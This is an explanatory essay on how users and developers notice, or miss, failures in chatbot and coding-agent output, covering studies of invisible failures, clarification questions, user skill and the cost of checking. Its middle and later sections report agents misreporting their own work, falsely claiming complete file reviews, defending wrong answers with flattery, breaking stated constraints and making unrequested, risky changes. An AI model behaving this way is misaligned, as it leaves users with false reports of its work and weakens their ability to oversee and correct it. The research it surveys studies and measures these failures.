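A lawyer who checks a chatbot's citations has to do it outside the chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Charlotin's entry on the case, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the decisions when the court and the other side challenged the citations, but ChatGPT had generated the copies too.

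Searching for the case name doesn't catch every citation error. In the analysis that Legal Reader cites, 53% of 3,609 errors were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer can check a quotation by searching for it in the decision, but may have to read the whole decision to find out whether it supports an argument. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites. If such tools make invented cases rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors will probably be misrepresentations of real cases, which take longer to find.

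Writers and editors have had similar trouble with quotations. Axios reports that The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier in 2026, a reporter who covered AI lost his job for publishing quotes that an AI had made up. According to a correction that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, the Times itself had attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, that was really an AI-generated summary of his views. The summary may have been fair, in which case an editor who knew his politics well would have had little reason to doubt the quote.

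## Failed chatbot conversations in which the user did not complain

People found out that the court cases were invented because somebody looked for them in a legal database. In most chatbot conversations, only the user reads the answer. Researchers who want to know how often people miss problems in everyday use therefore tend to work from chat logs, which contain what users typed but not what they noticed.

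In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, which first appeared in March 2026, Potts and Sudhof analysed 168,563 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. An AI model classified 29,640 of them (about 18%) as failing to achieve the user's goal. In 23,058 of these failures (78%), the user gave no overt sign of a problem, such as correcting the chatbot, expressing frustration or repeating the request.

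The 78% figure covers gaps that users did not report, which may include some they noticed. Estimating how many users missed a gap would require knowing how accurately the AI model judged the conversations and why users stopped typing.

### How AI models judged the conversations

The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection whose creators gave people free, anonymous access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats without identifying details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the quality of each conversation, listed signals such as a missed goal or unjustified confidence, and matched the failures to a set of types. Nobody asked the users whether they got what they wanted.

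In one example, a user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and ChatGPT named Baltimore. The user asked for the number, and ChatGPT gave 348 homicides. The user then asked about Chicago, and ChatGPT gave 492. When the user asked again which city had the most, ChatGPT switched to Chicago without mentioning its earlier answer. The labelling model flagged the contradiction and false confidence, and classified the conversation as a "confidence trap", in which a user accepts a wrong answer without challenging it.

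The model was right that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. But the user's questions about Chicago look a lot like a successful check on the first answer. People can check an answer without complaining, and a labeller that looks for complaints may miss such checks.

Potts and Sudhof repeated the labelling with two other models. Labelling with Claude Opus 4.6 produced a similar mix of failure types. GPT-5.2 left many more failures without a specific explanation, which Potts and Sudhof attribute to the model adding fewer tags overall. The agreement between the two Claude models is somewhat reassuring, but related models may make the same mistakes.

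A revised version of the paper uses 100,000 conversations and a more elaborate procedure. Three models, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, separately list signals, and Claude Opus 4.6 uses the lists to decide whether the conversation failed and whether the user reacted. The revision reports agreement between separate labellings on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). When labellers had only the conversation, agreement was 0.62 on whether there was a failure and whether it was visible, and 0.16 on the "walkaway", where the user stops replying. These figures rose to 0.77 and 0.59 when labellers also had the lists of signals, but sharing a list makes labellers more likely to give the same answer.

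The estimated failure rate also varied: it was 18% in the March version, 42% in a sample of 2,000 short exchanges in the revision, and 33% in a related study that Potts and Sudhof published in April. All three estimates used WildChat, but with different samples and methods. The share of failures without a complaint changed much less, from 78% in the March version to 79% in the revision.

Both authors work at Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford University. The company sells tools for "detecting conversation failures that standard monitoring misses" (Bigspin AI, *llms.txt*), so it benefits if people believe such failures are common. The authors have published their code and data, so sceptics can at least check the labels.

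### From related goals to confident errors

In the March version, the main patterns were drift and confident wrong answers. A conversation drifts when the chatbot moves from the user's goal to a related one. A tenant who asked what it costs to leave a lease early might get a page of sensible advice on negotiating the rent instead. Drift can be gradual, so there may be no single reply that looks like a mistake.

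A confident wrong answer does address the question, so to notice the error the user has to know the right answer, look it up, or catch the chatbot contradicting itself, as the user asking about Chicago did.

The revised version ranks the types differently, with the walkaway, the silent mismatch (a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask) and the confidence trap as the most common. Drift and the silent mismatch overlap a good deal, since both end with the chatbot serving the wrong goal, and separate labellings agreed only weakly on which conversations had drifted. The broad finding that many replies miss the user's goal is probably more reliable than the exact share of each type.

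Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where a program that crashes is hard to overlook and many users know enough to object. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing, where a user who wanted a sad poem and got a wistful one may be unsure whether the chatbot failed at all. An AI model reading the log is hardly better able to tell.

### Why users might say nothing

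In 63.5% of the conversations in the March version, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message in which they could have complained about the chatbot's reply. In longer conversations, 54.7% of failures had no overt sign.

These figures allow an estimate of where the invisible failures came from, assuming that one-message conversations never contained an overt sign of a problem.

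| | Failures | Overt sign from the user | No overt sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user message | about 15,100 | 0 | about 15,100 |
| More than one user message | about 14,500 | about 6,600 | about 7,900 |
| All conversations | 29,640 | 6,582 | 23,058 |

By this estimate, about two thirds of the invisible failures come from conversations in which the user typed nothing after seeing the answer.

In the longer conversations, users gave a sign of trouble in about 45% of failures. If the labels are right, they noticed at least that many, and probably more. This result is much more favourable than the 78% figure, but it is not typical of all users, because complaining makes a conversation longer, so people who complain are bound to be more common among the longer conversations.

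Leaving can be a reaction to a problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When sessions ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or repeated attempts at the same thing, users whom an AI model rated as novices at the task abandoned 19% of them, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Many of the novices must have known that something was wrong, since there was plenty of evidence of it in the session, but they may not have known what to ask for next.

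Even users who continue a conversation may show little sign of dissatisfaction. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could detect from a user's next message that the user had disliked the previous reply. They used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the messages followed a disliked reply, so random guessing would score 17.8% on their measure and a perfect detector 100%.

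Detectors that read only the user's message scored between 19% and 33%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26%. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a shop selling Apple Watches, disliked the result, and replied "SHORTER". On its own, that reply gives little sign of whether the user was annoyed or just making a small adjustment. Some detectors did better when they could compare the message with the user's previous one.

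The dataset is small, and users can dislike a correct reply or like a wrong one. Still, all of these users knew they were dissatisfied, and their next messages often showed little sign of it.

The interface may also affect how much feedback people give. Sharma and colleagues had 20 people do tasks with ordinary ChatGPT and with a version designed to make feedback easier. The participants gave more and better feedback with the redesigned version. It seems that users in ordinary chats stay silent at least some of the time because explaining a problem takes effort.

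The instructions that Potts and Sudhof gave the labelling model in the revised version don't separate users who missed a failure from users who noticed it and said nothing. They define an invisible failure as one that the user "did not catch" or did not react to, but also describe the user as leaving with "a false sense of success". That description fits a person who believes a wrong answer, but not one who closes the window in irritation. The 78% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share of these failures that users missed entirely, and the true share could be far lower.

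### The same questions with newer models

The models in these conversations were mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current ones. In the March version, Potts and Sudhof estimated that 94% of the failures would persist with a more capable model. To get this estimate, they had one AI model read a sample of failed conversations and judge whether each problem came from a lack of ability or from the way the chatbot behaved.

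One user asked for 75-word directions for a teacher leading the first meeting of a school's "professional learning community". The chatbot gave generic advice about welcoming people and breaking the ice, exceeded the word limit, and never asked about the pupils' age or the group's purpose. The labelling model attributed the failure to the chatbot's tendency to produce something plausible without asking for details, rather than to a lack of knowledge about such groups, and predicted that a more capable model would do the same.

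That prediction is plausible for this example, but in the revised version, Potts and Sudhof tested the general idea more directly. They had four newer models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) answer the requests from 2,000 one-message exchanges. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. This drop of more than three quarters is hard to reconcile with a prediction that 94% of failures would remain.

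One weakness of this comparison is that Claude Opus 4.6 made the final judgement on its own answers as well as the other models'. Another is that the requests came from people used to the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and people may ask for harder things as models improve. But the fall is so large that the labelling probably doesn't explain all of it.

Potts and Sudhof also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This finding means little, because the exchanges ended with the model's reply and no user saw the new answers or could complain about them. The experiment is good evidence that newer models fail less often on ordinary requests, but it can't show whether people have become better or worse at noticing the failures that remain.

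### Answering without asking

The reply to the teacher fits a common pattern. In 79% of the failures that Potts and Sudhof sampled for closer study in the March version, the chatbot answered when it could have asked what the user meant. Asking would sometimes prevent a gap that the user is unlikely to notice later. If the chatbot had asked the tenant "Might you need to leave before the year is out?", it would probably have mentioned the exit penalty in clause 19.

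Other research also finds that models ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several tests of this. In one, ten models all asked too few, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, AI agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

The models often seem able to recognise the problem. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could judge a question ambiguous when asked to, but rarely mentioned the ambiguity when just answering it. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. A user who uploads a lease before asking about it may therefore be less likely to get a clarifying question, even though the lease doesn't contain the user's plans.

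The 79% makes guessing look worse than it is, because it covers only failures, and after a failure it is easy to see what the chatbot should have asked. The revised version gives a better sense of how often guessing does harm. Its labellers found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without clarifying in 21.7% of the 2,000 exchanges, compared with 39.5% for the original answers. Since fewer than 10% of Sonnet's answers failed, more than half of those guesses must not have led to failure. All of these percentages are rough, because agreement between separate labellings on when a chatbot had answered without clarifying was poor (0.21).

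Asking more often also has drawbacks. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compared several strategies for handling ambiguous requests, using a program to simulate the user. The table shows the results on two collections of questions for the default behaviour, a strategy that asked the user many more questions, and DisPO, which asked only slightly more than the default.

| Questions | Strategy | Correct answers | Average conversation length | Average number of wrong assumptions |
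|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Default | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 |
| AmbigQA | Many questions | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 |
| AmbigQA | DisPO | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 |
| Ambrosia | Default | 66.2% | 1.84 | 0.89 |
| Ambrosia | Many questions | 61.7% | 3.33 | 0.34 |
| Ambrosia | DisPO | 68.7% | 2.00 | 0.68 |

Asking many questions cut wrong assumptions by more than 60%, but it made conversations much longer and slightly reduced the share of correct answers. Many of the questions were repetitive or irrelevant, and a real user might give up after two, even though a simulated user will answer four in a row. DisPO prevented fewer wrong assumptions, but it was slightly more accurate than the default and barely lengthened conversations. Asking a few well-chosen questions therefore seems more useful than asking questions habitually.

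### Skilled users and visible failures

If some people are better than others at noticing failures, their conversations should contain more complaints. Potts and Sudhof looked for this pattern in *A paradox of AI fluency* (April 2026). They sampled 1,000 English conversations from each month between May 2023 and July 2025, and 26,958 remained after a few were lost to technical problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how skilfully each user worked with the chatbot on a four-level scale.

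Potts and Sudhof then set aside 5,989 conversations that came from two unusual sources. Most used a template, widely shared online in 2023, for writing image-generator prompts, and the rest apparently came from a bot in a chat group for an online game. The template seldom worked well with the models of the time. People were using it during the period the March study covers, so it may account for some of the failures counted there too.

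In the remaining 20,969 conversations, something went wrong in 64% of those involving the most skilled users and 24% of those involving the least skilled. But only 22.1% of the most skilled users' failures were invisible, compared with 85.6% for the least skilled. Multiplying these rates gives about 14 invisible failures per 100 conversations for the most skilled users and 21 for the least skilled.

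| Per 100 conversations | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Something went wrong | 24 | 64 |
| The user reacted (visible failure) | 3 | 38 |
| The user did not react (invisible failure) | 21 | 14 |
| The user reacted to some problems but not others | under 1 | 12 |
| At least one problem drew no reaction | 21 | 26 |

The third row supports the paper's conclusion that novices have more invisible failures, though the difference (21 compared with 14) is much smaller than the one between 85.6% and 22.1%. The last row adds the mixed conversations, in which a user might correct a wrong date but not mention that the chatbot had ignored part of the request. With these included, however, skilled users left a problem unmentioned in more of their conversations than novices did.

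That doesn't mean skill makes people less observant, because the skilled users took on harder tasks, where more could go wrong. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. After adjusting for complexity, conversation length and subject, Potts and Sudhof found that each step up the skill scale roughly doubled the odds that a failure was visible, but raised the odds of a conversation without any failure by only about 12%.

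A more serious difficulty is that the study's link between skill and visible failure is partly circular, because AI models rated both from the same conversations. The signs of skill included refining the output over several messages and assessing it critically, while passively accepting replies was the strongest single marker of the two lowest skill levels. A user who objects to a bad answer in the chat is therefore likely to be rated as skilled and to have a visible failure, whereas a user who notices the same fault and fixes it in a word processor may be rated as unskilled and have an invisible one.

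Potts and Sudhof conclude that users should engage actively with AI and that product designers should encourage them to. This is reasonable advice, but the logs don't show that passive users would get the same results as the skilled users in the sample if they started asking questions. The skilled users may also have known more about their subjects.

Knowledge of the subject does seem to matter in the Claude Code sessions. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value and subject in the same month. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate or higher expertise. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and experts did only modestly better than intermediates. A model again rated expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude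 or Claude corrected the user, so the rating has some of the same circularity.

### Finished-looking work and fewer questions

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs that users checked Claude's output in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. An AI model recorded whether users did any of 11 things, such as stating their goal or checking a fact. The study included only conversations with several exchanges, which avoids the problem of users who never sent a second message.

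In about one in eight conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users put more effort into directing Claude in these conversations than in others, but they questioned its work less.

| Share of conversations in which users did this | With an artifact | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
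| Refined the output over several messages | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% |

The last three differences are only a few percentage points, but they are large relative to the low starting rates. Visible fact-checking, for example, was about 40% less common when Claude produced an artifact. The drop in how often users pointed out missing context is perhaps the most relevant to omissions like the tenant's exit penalty.

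Anthropic suggests that polished output may look finished, so users see no reason to question it. It also suggests that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and that people may check an artifact outside the chat, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The logs aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but the figures for refining the output show that users were not simply taking the first version and leaving.

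The study also found that users who refined their work over several messages were more likely to question Claude's reasoning (17.9%, compared with 3.2% for those who did not). Anthropic sensibly recommends treating the first reply as a starting point, but the finding doesn't show that sending more messages makes people more critical. Asking a sceptical question also continues the conversation, and somebody with a lot at stake is likely to do more refining and more questioning.

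Anthropic later extended the research to more than 50,000 conversations, including some with its coding agent and with Cowork, its agent for other office work. Anthropic's *Getting good at Claude* reports that people who had used Claude for longer gave more examples and clearer instructions about style, but were no more likely to evaluate its output critically. Similarly, the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* who often delegated work to agents were no better at fixing silent defects than those who seldom did.

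Some of the checking in these newer conversations would have left no trace in the chat, because when an agent edits a file, the user can look at the change or run the program without typing anything. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures largely miss this checking, but argues that looking catches only visible errors. A user who skims a tidy report can spot a broken table, but is less likely to notice a wrong assumption or a citation to the wrong source.

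## The departures that developers caught in 20,574 coding sessions

Programmers seem to object to AI output more readily than most chatbot users do. They often work with a coding agent for many messages, and they can see whether the program runs. To study how coding agents go wrong, Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. Developers noticed these intent gaps, so the episodes complement the chats that failed without complaint.

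### How the researchers found the episodes

All the sessions come from developers who chose to make their logs public. SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents, supplied 14,789 of them. The other 5,785 come from a growing collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) describe in *SWE-chat*. About 60% of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

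OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and listed candidate breakdowns, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it checked whether the quotations supported each of the 29,896 candidates and discarded 46% of them. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining breakdowns and judged 93% of them genuine.

In roughly 5,300 of the discarded candidates, the model criticised the agent but the developer showed no sign of objecting. Some of these criticisms were probably matters of taste, such as the view that the agent should have asked before acting. Others may have pointed to real gaps that the developer missed or let pass. Leaving them out makes the collection a more reliable record of complaints, but it also removes the cases most useful for studying what people overlook.

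### Instructions and intentions

Tang and colleagues make much the same distinction as Gabriel did, between an agent failing to carry out an explicit instruction and an agent misjudging what the developer meant beyond the literal words.

In their example of a misread intention, a developer asked only "could we paginate?" and got an endlessly scrolling page. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent replied that this wasn't necessary because the page already had "infinite scroll pagination".

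An agent can also mistake a question for a request. Another developer asked why one slide in a presentation was in landscape. The agent assumed the slide's format was an error and changed it, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

The table shows how often each kind of problem occurred. About 30% of the episodes have more than one label, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

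| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
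| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Broken constraints come first in the table, but they are also among the easiest departures to notice because the developer has already stated the rule. Someone who tells an agent to stop asking for confirmation will know at once when it asks again. The scrolling page was also obvious to anyone who opened it. A silent defect, such as a billing function that ignores refunds, might draw no complaint for months. The table therefore shows what developers complain about, which may differ considerably from what agents most often get wrong. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that small coding errors that developers fix themselves in the editor are especially likely to be missing.

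The same bias may affect the comparison between the two settings. Faulty code makes up 23% of episodes in editors and 8% on the command line. Command-line agents may write better code, or developers using an editor may notice more faults because the code is in front of them. The two groups used different agents for different tasks, so it's unclear from the logs which explanation is right.

### Inaccurate reports of the agent's own work

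A coding agent usually finishes with a short report on what it changed and tested. Developers often use this report to decide what to check, especially if they were doing something else while the agent worked. Faulty code may still fail when somebody tests it, but a false report of success can lead the developer to think no test is necessary. Misreporting is therefore a particularly serious obstacle to noticing departures, even though it ranks third in the table.

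One developer asked an agent to check a task item by item and confirm that everything was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten items were in place. The developer discovered a fault only when they tried to add an extra internet address and got an error, because the database had no column to store it.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such reports are, including those no user complained about. They took one report from each session in a random sample of SWE-chat sessions and compared its claims with the agent's record of commands, edits and results. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. For example, one agent said a list had infinite scrolling when the code had a "Load more" button.

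Complaints about inaccurate reports are much rarer. The 22.58% in the table is about 3,600 episodes, or fewer than one for every five sessions, although a session can contain many reports. Developers therefore probably let many inaccurate claims pass without comment. The comparison is rough because Yang's team applied a stricter standard than an annoyed developer would, and some of the inaccuracies they marked were minor. In one case, an agent miscounted files, but its comparison of the folders was still usable.

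Inaccurate reports often accompany real work, which makes them more believable. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. Resolving a challenged claim took a median of three further user messages and almost six minutes of recorded agent activity, though some cases took far longer.

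Newer agents have the same problem in controlled tests. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of documents or code. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, although it had room to read everything. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

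| What the agent told the user after an incomplete review | Share of 774 runs |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed to have reviewed everything | 52.8% |
| Did not mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Disclosed the gap | 19.6% |

Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed all the files missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A user who reads "I reviewed all the files" and sees a sensible list of problems has little reason to suspect that the agent missed others.

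Estimates of how common misreporting is depend heavily on the definition. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe overselling in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A misleading claim counted as severe if it had serious consequences, such as hiding an untested change to a live system, or if it was blatant, such as inventing test results. Most inaccurate reports are evidently less serious, but a developer deciding whether to rerun the tests needs the rate of all inaccurate reports.

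The agent's own record often contains enough to check its report, so another AI can do some of the checking. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report and the record and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of those they had identified. A version that checked specifically for the common patterns caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The researchers' labels may share some of the detector's mistakes, but the result suggests that asking an AI to look for particular kinds of error works better than asking it to look for errors in general.

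### What happened after developers objected

The logs show a resolution in only 9.33% of Tang and colleagues' episodes. More may have been resolved, because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. Someone whose program works may move on to the next task without saying so.

In 91.49% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. These figures are weak evidence that agents rarely catch their own mistakes, because episodes are in the data as a result of a developer objecting. An error that the agent fixed before anyone complained would seldom appear.

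Most of the episodes did little lasting harm. In 90.50% of them, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust, and in 8.44% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to undo. In one, an agent trying to set up a new login method repeatedly made changes that risked deleting the store of user accounts, and the developer said existing user data had been lost.

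Tang and colleagues warn that this low rate of damage depends on developers stepping in, which developers may not be able to keep doing as agents take on longer tasks. The figures cover only problems that somebody caught during the session. A problem that nobody noticed could cause damage weeks later, when there is no log to record it.

### Evidence that developers notice a great deal

In the April 2026 version of SWE-chat, which has almost 6,000 sessions, users pushed back after 39% of the agent's turns by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They interrupted about 5% of its turns. Only 44.3% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the changes developers saved to their projects.

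However, not every objection was a response to an intent gap, because Baumann and colleagues also count messages in which users change their minds, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". The AI model that labelled the messages agreed with human experts 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback. Tang and colleagues, whose data overlap with SWE-chat, grouped related messages into one episode and required clear evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer wanted. They found only about five episodes per 100 user turns on the command line. The true rate at which developers notice gaps could be well above that figure and well below Baumann and colleagues' pushback rate.

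Discarded code is also an imperfect sign of a flaw, because developers sometimes try an approach just to see what it looks like, and the code they then drop may have been exactly what they asked for. In a check of 100 deletions, 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in any form, so most deletions did discard code.

When the agent wrote nearly all of the saved code, developers pushed back about as often as when they shared the writing, but they kept more of the agent's work (59.0% compared with 38.2%). Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean the code suited them better or that they examined it less closely.

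Security scans give some reason to suspect the latter. The table shows how many possible vulnerabilities the saved changes introduced or fixed per 1,000 lines, based on an automatic scan.

| Who wrote the saved code | Introduced | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer only | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Developer and agent | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Agent, more than 99% | 0.76 | 0.52 |

When agents wrote almost all the code, developers kept more of it and the changes introduced more possible vulnerabilities. These changes also fixed more possible vulnerabilities, so they may have involved more security-sensitive work. The scanner also doesn't measure how much of the code anyone read.

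By September 2026, SWE-chat had more than tripled in size, and the share of agent-written code that survived had risen to 59.4%. The share of turns in which developers pushed back stayed fairly stable from January to September. Both results fit an improvement in the agents, but the mix of users and agents had also changed, with Claude Code's share of sessions falling from 85% to 69%.

SWE-chat can also understate how much people catch, because the tool does not save a session to the public project if the developer abandons everything the agent wrote. The dataset therefore lacks some of the most obvious failures, in which the user saw the result and gave up.

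### Why complaints can fall

Tang and colleagues found that the number of episodes per user turn fell significantly between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of this fall may come from the later months containing more command-line sessions, which had 5.1 episodes per 100 turns, compared with 13.2 in editor sessions. A complete switch from editor to command-line sessions would alone lower the rate by about eight episodes per 100 turns. The fitted trend implies a fall of about 12, so the switch could explain at most about two thirds of it.

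Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work also came to make up a smaller share of complaints, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a larger share. The share for broken constraints rose significantly in both editor and command-line sessions. The rise for inaccurate reports was not significant in either setting alone, so it may partly reflect the growth of command-line use, where such complaints are more common. Because complaints were falling overall, either problem could have taken a larger share without becoming more frequent.

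The remaining fall in complaints could come from better agents or from less checking. In this invented example, complaints halve in both later situations.

| | Flawed results per 100 requests | Share that draws a complaint | Complaints | Flawed results without a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 |
| Better agent, same checking | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Same agent, less checking | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |

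A manager who tracked only complaints would see the same improvement whether the agent got better or developers checked less. But unreported gaps would fall from eight to four with a better agent and rise to 14 with less checking. Researchers can't calculate a catch rate or tell which situation is closer to the truth from the logs, which provide only the number of complaints. They would have to examine a sample of results that nobody complained about, as Yang's team did with reports.

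Agents have probably improved, and users also seem to supervise them less closely as they gain experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an Anthropic study found that experienced users tend to let the agent proceed automatically instead of approving each action. They also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual, so they are still paying some attention.

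## The cost of checking, and a firm that doubled its code output

Experienced users who stop approving an agent's every action may be getting careless, or they may have learned that most of those checks aren't worth the trouble. To tell which, it helps to know how often the agent goes wrong, how much harm a missed mistake does, and the *checking cost*, which is the time and effort a user needs to find out whether an output does what they meant.

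### Why checking often costs more than producing

A chatbot can summarise a tenant's fourteen-page lease in a few seconds. To check whether the summary omits anything, the tenant has to read the lease, which might take half an hour. A faster chatbot would not reduce that reading time.

Checking also takes knowledge, and people often use AI for things they know little about. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) looked at hackathons, where teams build software against a tight deadline. Participants who tried to check AI output said they could not reliably judge it in fields they didn't fully understand. They also had to fit checking into the same few hours as building and presenting, and it seemed to be among the first things dropped. A developer surveyed for *What Needs Attention?* (2025) said that "AI often gets things subtly wrong that look right", so its suggestions took time to examine.

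For some tasks, checking a result is easier than producing it. Writing a program that sorts a long list of numbers quickly takes skill, but a few lines of code can confirm that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before and that no numbers have been added or lost. Sorting requires nothing else, so an output that passes both checks is correct, however the program produced it. Similarly, a mathematical proof may take years to find, but a computer can check every step if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. A person still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted to prove, but reading the theorem is usually much quicker than reading the proof.

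People's intentions seldom come in a form that can be tested automatically. No automatic test of the lease summary could have allowed for the tenant's possible move in the spring, because the tenant never mentioned it. Only the tenant knows some of what the summary needs to cover, so the tenant has to do part of the checking or describe those needs more fully.

Software can help users put the standard into words. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) tested a tool called TiCoder, which proposes tests and asks whether they match what the user wants. For the billing function, a test might be that a charge of 40 with a refund of 10 leaves a total of 30. Participants reported significantly less mental demand and effort when they judged AI-written code with TiCoder. They still had to judge the tests, and the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment were poor at judging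 AI-written assertions. But a single example with numbers is probably easier to judge correctly than a general condition.

### When a check is worth its cost

For a single output, a simple rule says to check when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output contains an intent gap, d is the chance that the check would find it, L is what the user would lose by missing it, and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that the check prevents.

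Suppose a missed gap leads to an hour of rework, and a four-minute check finds half of all gaps. If one output in five has a gap, the check saves an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes of rework, so it is worth doing. If the AI improves until only one output in twenty has a gap, the same check saves an average of 1.5 minutes, so it is no longer worth the four minutes it takes. The check breaks even when about 13% of outputs have a gap.

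| Situation | p | d | L | Average loss prevented | Worth four minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that is often wrong | 20% | 50% | 60 min | 6 min | Yes |
| Better AI | 5% | 50% | 60 min | 1.5 min | No |
| Better AI, a day's work at stake | 5% | 50% | 480 min | 12 min | Yes |
| AI that is often wrong, superficial check | 20% | 10% | 60 min | 1.2 min | No |

Skipping checks therefore becomes more reasonable as AI improves, although many small risks can add up to a large loss. Axios says people may stop fact-checking altogether if AI is right often enough, and that double-checking can use up the hours the AI saved. By this rule, skipping checks would make sense for a list of party games but not for a lease, where a missed clause can cost three months' rent.

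The last row of the table may describe a lot of the checking people do in practice. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* reran the example from the brief, which takes little time but has almost no chance of exposing a silent defect.

A slower check can save time overall. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people given three paragraphs from the source took about eight seconds longer per entry than people given an AI explanation, but caught about twice as many of the wrong entries (81% compared with 41%). With 30% of entries wrong and ten minutes lost for each missed error, the paragraphs would prevent an average loss of about 146 seconds per entry and the explanations about 74. Even after subtracting the extra eight seconds, the paragraphs would save over a minute more per entry. This estimate leaves out the losses from rejecting correct entries, which people with the paragraphs did more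 often.

Asking the chatbot whether it is sure takes even less time but may not help much. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tried to expose mistakes in AI output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used flattery and other persuasion to defend its answer.

The hardest part of applying the rule is guessing p. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students who received the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about maths had no significant effect, and some participants said they had trusted the chatbot's maths from the start. Some also said the time limit made them check less. A warning seems to help only if it changes what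 people believe about the task.

### When other people bear the loss

In the examples so far, the person who decides whether to check also bears the consequences of a missed gap. At work, the consequences often fall on somebody else. Suppose one output in five has a gap, and a missed gap takes ten minutes of the user's time and fifty of a colleague's. The four-minute check prevents an average loss of six minutes between them, but only one of those minutes is the user's, so a user who considers only their own time will skip it.

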